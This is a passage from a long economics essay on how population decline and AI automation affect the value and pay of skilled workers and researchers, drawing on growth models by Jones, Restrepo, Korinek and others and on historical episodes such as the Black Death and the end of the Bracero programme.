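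Bloom and colleagues looked at single technologies because an economy-wide figure could mislead if researchers had spread across more products while each team stayed as productive as ever. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for half a century, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year for crop seeds, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms they examined.

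The main objection, as an OECD chapter on the dispute explains, is that Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, which critics doubt are the right test. A team that adds two bushels to a field's yield every year is arguably as productive as ever, even though two bushels are a smaller percentage of a bigger harvest. The values of β partly answer this objection. If β is below 1, equal absolute gains become easier with time even as equal percentage gains become harder. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports a β of only 0.2 for computer chips, which supports the critics in that case. For corn and soybeans it is 6 or 7, and for the economy as a whole about 3, which means that even absolute gains have become harder to get. Rising difficulty therefore describes the past century much better, and the lower ceiling is the more credible one.

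### Fewer users for every idea

A smaller supply of ideas seems like a reason to value each thinker more. Jones calculates the value of one more person to a society that takes account of the ideas that person will add. His equations for knowledge also imply a simpler measure, the value of one year's ideas to everyone alive at the time.

The derivation has three steps. In a year, N people add α × N^λ × A^(1−β) to the stock of knowledge. One more person adds λ × α × N^(λ−1) × A^(1−β), which is the rate at which that total rises with N. Each unit of knowledge raises the income of all N people, so multiplying by N gives the extra income for society as a whole:

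value of one more thinker's ideas = λ × α × N^λ × A^(1−β)

At a given stock of knowledge, the social value of one more thinker is proportional to N^λ, where N is the population. If the population halves, each idea has half as many users. But the remaining thinkers duplicate each other's work less, so one more of them finds about 19 percent more ideas when λ is 3/4. Together, these effects reduce the thinker's social value to about 59 percent of what it was. Without any duplication (λ = 1), it would drop to half.

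This counts only the people alive in the year of the discovery. If the population keeps shrinking by 1 percent a year, the idea will also have fewer users each year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that reduces its lifetime value by another quarter.

The last term of the formula works in the opposite direction. A society with fewer people in its past has made fewer discoveries, which leaves easier ones to find. Suppose two worlds have populations that grow at the same rate, with one always half as large as the other. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, the smaller world ends up with 23 percent less knowledge, and one more thinker there is worth 77 percent as much as in the larger world. That is better than 59 percent but still a loss. This comparison understates the loss people will actually face, because knowledge does not shrink when population does. Our descendants will have fewer users for each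 idea, and earlier generations will already have found the easy ones.

Jones's own calculation of family policy leads to a similar conclusion. Parents in his model choose how many children to have without counting the ideas those children might give to other people, so they have too few. A government that did count them would want more births. But as population falls and knowledge accumulates, the ideas that one more child would contribute become less important, and eventually even that government would accept a shrinking population. This contradicts the intuition that minds must become more valuable as they become rarer. In his main example, where the population falls by 0.5 percent a year, the point of no return comes when productivity growth drops to 0.1 percent a year. Starting from 1 percent growth, that takes about 240 years in his equations, so the result gives little reason for urgency.

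A smaller population can also reduce private demand for researchers through the market-size effect, because a company has to recover the cost of an invention from its sales. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and would earn $150 from each of 10 million patients. The company would make $500 million. With 5 million patients it would lose $250 million, so it would not hire chemists to develop the drug. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, nobody has a reason to do research if the population is too small. In Sasaki and Hoshida's model, as the population shrinks, people leave research until technological progress stops.

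Jones's own model avoids this problem because everyone in it has ideas during ordinary work, without a research budget. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Companies care about how much money their customers have as well as how many there are, so rising incomes can make up for falling numbers. In Jones's example, income per person starts out growing by 1 percent a year while population falls by 1 percent, so total spending is flat at first and then shrinks. The market-size effect is therefore gradual, and it is worst for products that everyone buys once, such as vaccines.

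### What remains of the claim

The social value of each thinker does rise if the number of thinkers falls while the rest of the population does not. With the same λ, if half the researchers disappeared and the number of users stayed the same, one more researcher would be worth about 19 percent more. As in the wage formula, a mind becomes more valuable when there are fewer minds of its kind relative to the people who want what it produces. A decline that affects everyone equally does not change that ratio.

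The effects of population decline also depend on where it happens. An accountant in Japan can benefit from a shortage of accountants there, because wages depend largely on the local labour market. But ideas cross borders, and as Jones points out, Singapore's growth also relies on inventions from other countries. A fall in Singapore's population would therefore do little to slow improvements in the technology it uses. So national shortages can push up some people's pay decades before world population decline has much effect on progress.

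How soon that effect arrives depends on how many people do research. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 points of this to population growth. Most of the rest came from changes that cannot continue forever. A rising share of people working in research supplied 0.7 points and better education 0.5. Most of the remainder came from more people having jobs and from a decline in the discrimination that kept women and Black Americans out of work that suited them.

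The share of people who work in research could still rise a great deal. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If that share rose sevenfold, the number of researchers would stay level through almost two centuries of population decline at 1 percent a year. *A shrinking global population could slow technological progress*, an article in *The Economist* about Jones's work, cautions that each additional researcher would probably achieve less than the one before. Even so, a shortage of researchers in this century would depend more on who gets the chance to become one than on how many people are born.

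Jones's equations also give a rough idea of what such a chance is worth. If new ideas raise incomes by 1 percent a year, λ is 3/4 and about 1.25 people in a thousand do research, one more researcher working for a year adds about six average incomes to the world's output in the following year. The benefit then fades by perhaps 2 percent a year, since others would have found some of the same things later. Official counts leave out much of the research in new and small firms. If the true number of researchers is five times as high, the gain falls to a little over one average income, which is still a good return when it recurs for decades. New researchers might also be less productive than existing ones, although that is far from obvious if poverty or their sex kept them out.

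The economic models therefore give a strong reason to develop unused talent, because ideas benefit many people who never pay for them. This reason also held when the world's population was growing quickly, and it becomes somewhat weaker as the number of users falls. Talented people should earn more only in places and occupations where the number of skilled people falls faster than the number of customers. Both conclusions assume that research needs people, which Jones himself thinks AI might change.

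## Economic models of machine substitution: when AI caps the price of human thought

The scarcity models leave out an employer's option of having a machine do the same work. The replacement cost of a skill is the cost of having a machine do that work to the same standard. Pay settles at the lower of the replacement cost and the wage that scarcity alone would produce.

Suppose a shortage of accountants would raise their pay from $60 an hour to $64. If a machine costs $100 for the same hour of work, employers pay accountants the full $64. If it costs $62, pay rises only to $62. If it costs $30, the shortage doesn't affect pay, because employers had no reason to pay more than $30 even before it began. When more accountants retire, employers buy more machine work, and the remaining accountants accept $30 or move to something that pays better.

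"The same standard" includes the cost of checking. If a program does the hour's work for $5 but a person on $60 an hour needs 25 minutes to check it, the replacement cost is $30. A shortage of people able to check the work would raise that cost, which can lift the ceiling a little even where machines do most of the work.

### Restrepo's model

Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale University and, since May 2025, a member of an advisory council to the AI company Anthropic. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where these ceilings end up if AI can eventually do everything that people do for pay. The machine input in his model is compute, the computing power used to run AI systems. People and compute can each do any kind of work:

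work done = hours of human labour + (compute ÷ α)

Here α is the compute needed to replace one hour of a person's work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. A finite α can still be very large, so people may keep doing work that a machine could do because the compute is worth more elsewhere. For physical work, "compute" also covers the energy the machines need.

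Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires ever more of it or drives its price up without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it at a moderate price. He suggests crafts, hospitality and, with some humour, academic economics as examples.

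Compute eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people alone did one kind, the amount done would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew with the supply of compute. Each extra hour of that work would become more valuable, until it was worth using even a very large amount of compute to do it. The price of supplementary work doesn't rise like this, so some of it may still be done only by people.

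Once compute does some of all the bottleneck work, it also sets the pay. If an hour of accounting takes 15 units of compute, an accountant who works for an hour frees 15 units for other uses. At $2 a unit, that hour is worth $30:

hourly wage = value of a unit of compute × units needed to replace an hour of the worker's most compute-intensive work

This formula does not include the number of accountants, so if half of them retired, the others would still earn $30. In Restrepo's model, the same rule applies to bottleneck skills in general. In supplementary work that machines don't do, a shortage can still raise pay, but only up to the cost of the compute needed to do the job.

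Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, because the human contribution is fixed while compute keeps growing. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21, which makes them equivalent to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The end state is probably less remote than this comparison suggests, since a program does not have to imitate a whole brain to check a contract. The less compute a task requires, the lower the ceiling on what a person can earn by doing it.

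In *Discussion*, a published response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that no amount of compute can replace some work, such as that of athletes, whom people watch because they are human. Restrepo answers a similar point about therapists by arguing that enough compute could make up for any missing "human touch", and he asks whether parents would really refuse a far better diagnosis for a sick child because a machine made it. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients want the result, but much less so for sport.

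### Average pay and the pay of each skill

Workers can still earn wages as the labour share approaches zero, because total income grows enormously in this model and a small part of it can exceed everything that workers earn now. Restrepo also argues that average wages must end up at least as high as before AI.

Suppose workers earned an average of $50 an hour before AI. Once AI is in use, a group with the usual mix of skills could move to a place without it, work in the old way and still produce an average of $50 an hour. In a competitive market, workers are paid what they add to output, so if the AI economy had been paying this group an average of only $45, their move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers and machines to produce as much as possible, so no such move can raise output. Average pay in the AI economy must therefore be at least $50.

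The argument applies only to average pay. If half the workforce are accountants whose pay falls from $60 to $30, and half are nurses whose pay rises from $40 to $80, the average goes up from $50 to $55 while every accountant loses half their income.

This argument also fails if production needs something else that is scarce. People in the AI-free place would need farmland and electricity, and data centres might outbid them. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited because AI would help to expand the energy supply. He shows that wages and land rents added together would still rise, but a worker who owns no land could still be worse off. His comparison also starts from an economy with no computers. Thompson and colleagues call the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the move to full automation starts from today's partial automation.

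How a skill loses its wage premium depends on what is holding automation back. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, pay adjusts gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only a method is missing, pay can drop as soon as somebody finds the method. Until then, the scarcity argument holds in full, and people who can do the last unautomated part of a bottleneck may earn a great deal because everyone needs the work and only they can do it. For a student who spends eight years training for such a skill, the return depends on how long the method takes to find.

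### Research without a growing population

Restrepo extends the model to science, using the same equation as Jones for how ideas get harder to find. Jones used it to show that a shrinking population puts a ceiling on knowledge. In Restrepo's version, compute can do research too, so in the long run technology improves at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly the difficulty rises. If β is 3, as Jones estimates for the whole American economy, and compute grows by 9 percent a year, technology improves by 3 percent a year even while the population shrinks.

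This weakens the strongest reason for developing unused talent, which was that a researcher's discoveries are worth far more to society than the researcher's salary. In this model, a certain amount of compute adds as much to knowledge as one more researcher. If that compute costs $50,000 a year, society should not spend $80,000 a year on training and employing a person to make the same discoveries. The replacement cost therefore limits both what society should spend on an extra researcher and what the researcher can earn. But because ideas are nonrival, companies will buy too little compute for research, just as they hire too few researchers. Where neither money nor compute is available, an extra researcher is still worth much more than their salary.

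The result also depends on compute continuing to grow. Thompson and colleagues report that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but by only 4 percent between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have done more to make up for the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

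### Weak links

Restrepo's conclusions depend on machines becoming able to do every bottleneck task. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, examine what happens if machines still can't do a few tasks. They treat tasks as weak links, meaning that every task is necessary and one done slowly or badly limits overall output. For example, a bakery with unlimited dough but one oven can sell only as much bread as the oven can bake.

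The strength of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, more of one task is a poor substitute for too little of another. Suppose that machines begin to do some tasks in unlimited quantities, and that these tasks previously made up a share s of the economy. If nothing else changes, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, output would rise by less than 1 percent.

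Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all intellectual work, which they assume receives half of all pay and therefore a third of national income. Unlimited thinking raises output by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3. (Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports this figure from Jones's published essay, while the draft with Tonetti rounds it to 18.) The gain is 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and output more than triples if σ is 0.75. The calculation also leaves out any discoveries that the extra thinking would produce, so 19 percent is a poor guide to the long run.

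Once the automated tasks are free, all income goes to whoever supplies the remaining tasks. In the 19 percent case, those suppliers used to receive two thirds of output and now receive all of a larger output, so they earn nearly 80 percent more for the same work. Some of this gain goes to the owners of machines and buildings. If displaced office workers also move into the remaining jobs, each worker has less equipment and pay rises by less.

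Computers provide some evidence that income moves away from what machines do well. Jones's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025) reports that although computers are now almost everywhere, the share of American output paid for them fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent over 25 years, because their price fell faster than their number grew. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) gives the example of corn. Machines harvest it so cheaply that a pound costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and shop work.

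Workers should therefore want the machines that replace them to be much cheaper than they are. A machine that costs $58 an hour replaces a worker who cost $60 but barely lowers the price for customers. One that costs 50 cents an hour also replaces the worker, but it makes the product almost free and leaves customers with more money to spend on things that still need human work.

### Who the weak links are

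In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) infers from this mechanism that "talented people are the scarce input" and that weak links earn high returns. He points to radiologists, whose numbers and pay have risen since the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating three quarters of their tasks can make the remaining quarter more valuable. Uber drivers would not benefit in this way, because a self-driving car leaves them no remaining tasks.

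However, an essential task may not pay well if most people can do it, because newcomers keep the wage down. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) finds that the effect on an occupation depends on which of its tasks machines remove. When they remove the simple ones, the job becomes harder, fewer people can do it and pay rises. When they remove the expert ones, more people qualify and pay tends to fall, even though each worker produces more. If AI took over diagnosis and left people to reassure the patient, reassurance might become the weak link, but doctors would not necessarily be paid for the years they spent learning to diagnose.

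Jones expects some intellectual weak links to last. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. That described research fairly when computers only calculated, but the claim is less certain now that AI systems also propose hypotheses. Jones himself reports that a reasoning model took five minutes to correctly solve a problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard.

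### Three long-run scenarios

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both production and research. The outcome depends on the last few tasks:

| Tasks left to people | Share of income paid to capital | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|
| A small fixed share (3 percent), forever | Eventually falls to zero | Accelerates for decades, then slows towards 0.5 percent a year |
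| A share that keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Stays near 37 percent | Keeps accelerating slowly |
| None after a certain date | Rises to 100 percent | Explodes |

Workers therefore end up with either all the income or none of it, depending on whether 3 percent of tasks remain impossible to automate. If machines improve at the pace of American business as a whole since 1950, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. In that case, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

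These are illustrations more than forecasts. To estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in various years, a measurement they call "heroic". They also assume that the population grows by 1 percent a year. This assumption matters a great deal in the slower version, where the human share shrinks but never vanishes. Their formula there makes long-run growth proportional to population growth, so a stable population gives zero growth. In the version based on the computer industry, growth explodes even if the population is stable. A shrinking population therefore remains a serious drag on progress if AI resembles past automation, but hardly matters if AI improves as computers have.

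### If machines think before they can work with their hands

Restrepo's model allows α to differ between kinds of work but does not specify which kind machines take over first. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds an assumption based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find hard, such as logic and mathematics, are often easy for computers, while tasks people find easy, such as walking across a cluttered room or handling a soft object, are very hard for them. The paper therefore assumes that α is low for thinking and very high, or even infinite, for some essential physical work.

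As compute grows, machines do all the thinking and people do the physical work that machines cannot. Production needs both, so every increase in machine thinking makes an hour of manual work more valuable. Labour keeps a constant share of income as long as machines cannot do the physical work, but workers earn that share through manual work. An electrician's pay rises in line with the economy, while an accountant who stays in accounting earns only what the compute to do the same work would cost. Retraining as an electrician narrows the gap, though the accountant's skill with figures earns nothing extra in that job.

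Scarcity of workers matters again in this economy because it raises wages for physical work. If income is split equally between thinking and physical work (an illustrative assumption), and the workforce shrinks by 10 percent while compute stays the same, manual wages rise by about 5 percent. Andreessen's premium for the remaining workers could therefore be real without raising the value of human intellect.

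The weak point is the assumption that some physical work can't be automated. If automating it only requires a very large amount of compute, enough growth in compute will eventually make that possible, and the model returns to Restrepo's result. Better robots would make this happen sooner. Yet the order of automation that Bara assumes is plausible for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for that long include calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Only one of their examples, negotiating a delicate business deal, depends mainly on the kind of ability that universities select for.

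### The point at which wages turn down

Other models treat labour as a single input and look for the point at which automation stops raising wages and starts lowering them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they require and lets machines take over progressively harder ones. Automation raises wages at first, because it makes the economy more productive and moves people into the remaining tasks. As those tasks run out, too many workers compete for them. Wages fall until a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital, even though some tasks still need people.

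In their model, labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches:

capital ÷ (capital + labour)

With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, that happens when machines do 91 percent of tasks. In one of their examples with this ratio, wages climb steeply until automation passes 80 percent and then fall by about 85 percent. A smaller workforce delays the turning point only slightly, so population decline gives wages very little protection if machines keep taking over tasks. If a fifth of the workers disappeared and the capital stayed, the turning point would move from 91 to 93 percent.

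More capital helps more, because it makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both rise forever. If full automation arrives within twenty years, or within five, growth is up to ten times faster, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks, perhaps most office work, and leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse there too, then recover once investment has caught up. Someone leaving university during such a collapse could spend many years waiting for the recovery.

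In an extension of the model, workers have different skills. A shrinking group of "superstar" workers, whose tasks machines cannot yet do, earns ever higher wages, while the labor of most of the workforce loses value. This supports spending on exceptional talent for a time, but fewer and fewer people qualify as exceptional. Society could also reserve some jobs, such as judge and priest, for people. With enough of these "nostalgic jobs", wages keep growing even after machines can do every job.

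*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI together with longer lives and falling fertility. In the model, extra AI raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by competing with workers. On balance, wages fall if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is greater than 1 ÷ α, where α now stands for the share of income that goes to ordinary capital. With a share of 0.33, the threshold is about 3.03.

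Suppose that labour and AI start out contributing equally, and the amount of AI then doubles while ordinary capital stays the same. In Yango's production function, wages rise by about 7 percent if the elasticity is 2, his main assumption, and fall by about 9 percent if it is 10.

Yango considers values above the threshold implausible because published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates come from studies of tractors, factory equipment and older computers, and he acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. A system that can do an accountant's whole job is a much closer substitute for the accountant than a calculator was. The threshold is therefore more useful than Yango's judgement that values above it are implausible. The same AI could be above the threshold for accountants and below it for nurses, which a model with only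 one kind of worker cannot show.

### Comparative advantage

One reply to all these models is that people will keep their work because compute is limited. This reply relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade, even when one is better at everything, if each concentrates on the work for which it gives up least. Noah Smith's essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, first published on Noahpinion in 2024, brought the argument to a wide audience. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies it to radiologists, arguing that the compute used to talk to one patient could have read thousands of scans instead.

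Suppose an AI server can do ten firms' accounts in an hour and a bookkeeper can do one firm's. The server could instead spend that hour designing drugs, which would be worth $500. Using it for accounts would therefore mean giving up $50 of drug design for each firm. Firms can justify paying the bookkeeper up to $50 an hour, even though the server is ten times as fast.

Now suppose that companies build many more servers. The best drug projects already have all the compute they can use, so another server-hour of drug design adds only $50. Using a server for accounts now means giving up just $5 of drug design per firm. The bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage and can still find work, but at no more than $5 an hour. Comparative advantage may therefore leave work for everyone, but that work can pay very little when compute is abundant.

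Restrepo identifies the mistake in the stronger version of the argument, which assumes that people and machines will each specialise completely, as two countries do in a simple textbook example. When one trading partner is far larger, it makes both goods and its costs set the price of both. AI would be the large partner, so the cost of compute would set the price of bookkeeping even for firms that employ people to do it.

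Comparative advantage does not ensure that there will be as many jobs as people who want them, or that pay will cover the cost of living. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates this with horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before the car. *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that everyone could have a job while pay fell and the owners of capital took the gains. Smith accepts part of this. When he reposted his essay, he explained that he had said plentiful, well-paid work was possible, not certain.

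Low pay in dollars would matter less if prices fell too. AI Frontiers describes a shoemaker who competes with a machine and earns less for each pair, but can buy more because machines have made almost everything else cheaper. The shoemaker might well be better off than today. Machines can lower the price of clothes, software and medical advice, whose cost is mostly labour or thought. They can do much less about the price of a home in a popular city, where land is scarce and the owners of compute can bid for it too.

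Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to expect high pay only while valuable new uses for compute appear as fast as the supply of compute grows. A shrinking population does not make this more likely, because it means fewer customers for those uses as well as fewer bookkeepers. In the example, the bookkeeper's pay fell from $50 to $5 while the number of bookkeepers stayed the same, and halving that number would not have restored the pay.

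## Historical episodes in which workers or experts became scarce or plentiful

The models described so far depend on assumed figures, but economists have also measured what happened when the number of workers or experts changed for reasons unrelated to their pay. They call such an event a natural experiment because it changes one thing, such as the number of workers, almost as a deliberate trial would. It is most informative when the change did not affect some people, since their experience indicates what would have happened to everyone else without it.

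### The Black Death

In October 1347, Genoese ships carried plague from the Crimea to the Sicilian port of Messina. Over the next five years it killed between 30 and 50 percent of the people of Europe and the Middle East, according to *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022). The plague is useful to economists because, as Jedwab and colleagues point out, it left buildings and equipment standing and did not single out any age, class or skill. Bombs, by contrast, destroy factories as well as workers, and famines kill more of the poor.

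Each survivor therefore had more land and tools. The first years were chaotic, but wages and income per person then rose. In simple theory, losing 40 percent of the workers would raise wages by about 29 percent if half of all income went to the owners of land and other property, though that share is only a guess for the fourteenth century. A population shrinking by 0.5 percent a year takes about a century to fall by 40 percent. Machines wear out much sooner than that, so modern workers should expect a smaller gain.

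The gain lasted only in some parts of Europe. A shortage of workers ends when the population recovers, so a permanent gain needs another cause. Jedwab and colleagues link the plague to the end of serfdom in western Europe, to stronger states and to a shift of economic activity towards the north-west. *The Black Death and the origins of the ‘Great Divergence’ across Europe* (Pamuk, 2007) also suggests that some of the changes behind Europe's later prosperity date from this period. How much the plague contributed to these changes is far less certain than the rise in wages that followed it.

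Skilled workers gained less than labourers after the plague. *The skill premium and the 'Great Divergence'* (van Zanden, 2009) compares the pay of skilled and unskilled building workers in more than a dozen European countries and regions. Before the plague, skilled workers in western Europe earned on average 128 percent more than unskilled ones. From the early fifteenth to the late nineteenth century, the gap averaged 55 percent, much smaller than in most other parts of the world.

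The relative-wage formula does not predict this fall in the craftsmen's premium, because a disease that kills carpenters and labourers at the same rate leaves their ratio unchanged. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of craftsmen per labourer would have had to rise by nearly 80 percent to lower the premium so far. Cheaper credit is a more plausible cause. Interest rates in Europe fell by about half after the plague, and training takes years to pay off. If an apprentice goes unpaid for the first seven years of a forty-year working life and the interest rate is 10 percent, he must then earn about twice a labourer's wage to make up for those years. At 5 percent, one and a half times is enough. More people then find training worthwhile, and competition among them lowers the premium.

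If population decline lowers interest rates again, it could therefore reduce the pay of trained people relative to everyone else. But the medieval skill premium stayed low for centuries after Europe's population had recovered, so the shortage of people and its immediate effect on credit can't fully explain the low premium. Van Zanden's data also come from building crafts, so they provide little evidence about the pay of scholars or physicians. The available evidence suggests that the largest labour shortage in European history raised the pay of unskilled workers relative to skilled ones.

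### Mexican farm workers and the tomato harvester

American farmers in the 1960s lost workers because of a political decision, and they had more machines to turn to than medieval employers did. From 1942 the Bracero programme let them hire Mexicans on contracts of between six weeks and six months, and it grew to supply almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy's administration began to restrict the programme in 1962, and President Johnson's ended it on the last day of 1964, to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. Supporters of the ban thought the outcome was obvious, and a Berkeley sociologist told Congress that extending the programme was like "repealing the law of gravity".

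Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether the ban on braceros raised farm wages, using government archive records of the number of braceros in each state. In six states, including California and Texas, braceros made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in 1955. Other states had fewer, and some had none. If the ban raised wages, they should have risen most where farms lost the largest share of their workers.

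The researchers calculated that in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of seasonal labour, farm wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing else, or by about 3 percent if they could only adjust the amount of equipment of the kind they already used. But wages in the states that had relied on braceros rose no faster than elsewhere. The estimated effect was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and precise enough to rule out both predictions. Farms did not hire more Americans either.

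Machines that roughly doubled the tomato harvest per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few California growers had bought one. They adopted the machines rapidly once the braceros left. Growers in Ohio, which the ban on braceros did not affect, did not make the same switch.

This can keep wages unchanged. Suppose, for example, that picking a field takes four workers by hand or two by machine. A district with 100 fields and 300 workers can pick 50 fields by hand and 50 by machine. If it loses 60 workers, it can pick 20 by hand and 80 by machine. Each field still has the number of workers its method requires, so an extra worker is worth the same as before and the wage does not change. It would start to rise only after growers had switched every field to machines.

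For crops such as lettuce, asparagus and strawberries, no comparable machine existed. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops and found large, lasting falls in production for five of them. Some workers who stayed with these crops may have done very well. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) describes an older study by the economist Donald Wise, who estimated that wages for harvesting winter melons in California rose by 67 percent. Production fell by 23 percent, and farms employed far more native workers but fewer people in total. This is consistent with the state figures, which average wages across many crops, because melons were a small part of a state's farming. It suggests that a shortage of workers raises wages sharply only where employers have no machine to buy, and that even then employers may grow less.

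Illegal immigration from Mexico is unlikely to have hidden a wage effect by replacing the braceros on a large scale. Over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the following years. Politicians also do not seem to have ended the programme because machines had already made it unnecessary. Members of Congress from the states that used it most continued to support it.

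The harvester's history also shows that a machine can limit pay before many employers own one. If a tomato picker asked for more in 1965, the grower could consider buying a harvester instead, since they had been on sale for years. Robots may now limit pay in a similar way in some ageing countries.

### Fewer new graduates than expected

Farm work is easy to learn, so the Bracero ban does not show what happens when training limits the supply of workers. The best evidence on that comes from *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?* (Card and Lemieux, 2001). Over the three decades before the study, the pay gap between American men with a college degree and those who had stopped after high school doubled among younger men but hardly changed among older men.

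Card and Lemieux trace the difference to the supply of graduates at each age. The growth of college education had slowed from one generation to the next, so there were fewer young graduates than the earlier trend would have produced, while older generations had already finished their education. Employers can only partly substitute a 55-year-old graduate for a 28-year-old, who costs less and may know newer methods but has less experience. A shortage in one age group therefore raises pay mainly in that group.

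The relative-wage formula also applies here, using an elasticity for replacing graduates of one age with those of another. Suppose this elasticity is 5, and young graduates are 20 percent scarcer, relative to young people without degrees, than they would have been on the old trend. Their premium then rises by about 4.5 percent relative to older graduates' premium. If employers treated the two age groups as identical, the premium would change equally for both.

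Comparing age groups helps to separate supply from demand. Computers raised demand for graduates during these decades, but that alone should have benefited older graduates as well. Young graduates may have gained more because they had learned to use computers at college. Britain offers a test of this explanation, because its government expanded higher education quickly between 1988 and 1994. Goos (2007) found that the premium then fell for the youngest British workers. Demand for computer skills did not collapse in those years, so the result supports the explanation from supply. However, universities that admit many more students probably admit some weaker ones, who would have earned less anyway, and this may account for part of the fall.

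This is the clearest historical support for the claim that scarcity makes trained people more valuable, at least in pay. It agrees with Autor and colleagues' finding that slower growth in supply explains most of the faster rise in the American premium after 1979. But young workers were abundant, since the Americans who started work in the 1980s belonged to the large generations born after the Second World War. The premium rose because too few of them, relative to demand, had degrees, so population decline alone would not recreate that shortage.

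### The arrival of the Soviet mathematicians

Graduates' pay doesn't measure what they discover. Mathematicians publish most of their discoveries, so in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran were able to study a sudden increase in experts by counting papers and citations.

For decades the Soviet authorities kept their mathematicians apart from the West. They opened letters from foreign countries and required permission to publish abroad. In 1936 a newspaper campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, a prominent Moscow mathematician, of saving his best results for foreign journals, and his colleagues began to publish almost entirely in Russian. As a result, Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different problems. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only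 0.06 on statistics.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated. About 30 percent settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Almost nobody had predicted the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their fields to work alongside or avoid the newcomers. The economists Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet mathematics to those whose work did not.

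At first the exchange delighted many Americans. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that it had been "fantastic". But over the following years, Americans in the Soviet specialities published less than expected from their earlier careers. They became less likely to write an outstanding paper, and those with weaker records became more likely to move to a lesser university or stop publishing. This lost output roughly equalled what the émigrés published in the United States, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics.

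The émigrés' students published more over their careers than other students at the same universities, but students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet-style fields published less. The second group's losses outweighed the first group's gains.

Borjas and Doran attribute the losses to limited posts and limited attention. Suppose a department has money for ten professors. If a brilliant émigré takes one of the posts, the American who would have had it must go elsewhere, even if the émigré's ideas help the other nine. Journals also have limited pages, and readers have limited time. Borjas and Doran compared countries that received many émigrés with countries that received few but whose researchers had to compete with Soviet papers for journal space. They concluded that competition for posts and competition for attention both mattered.

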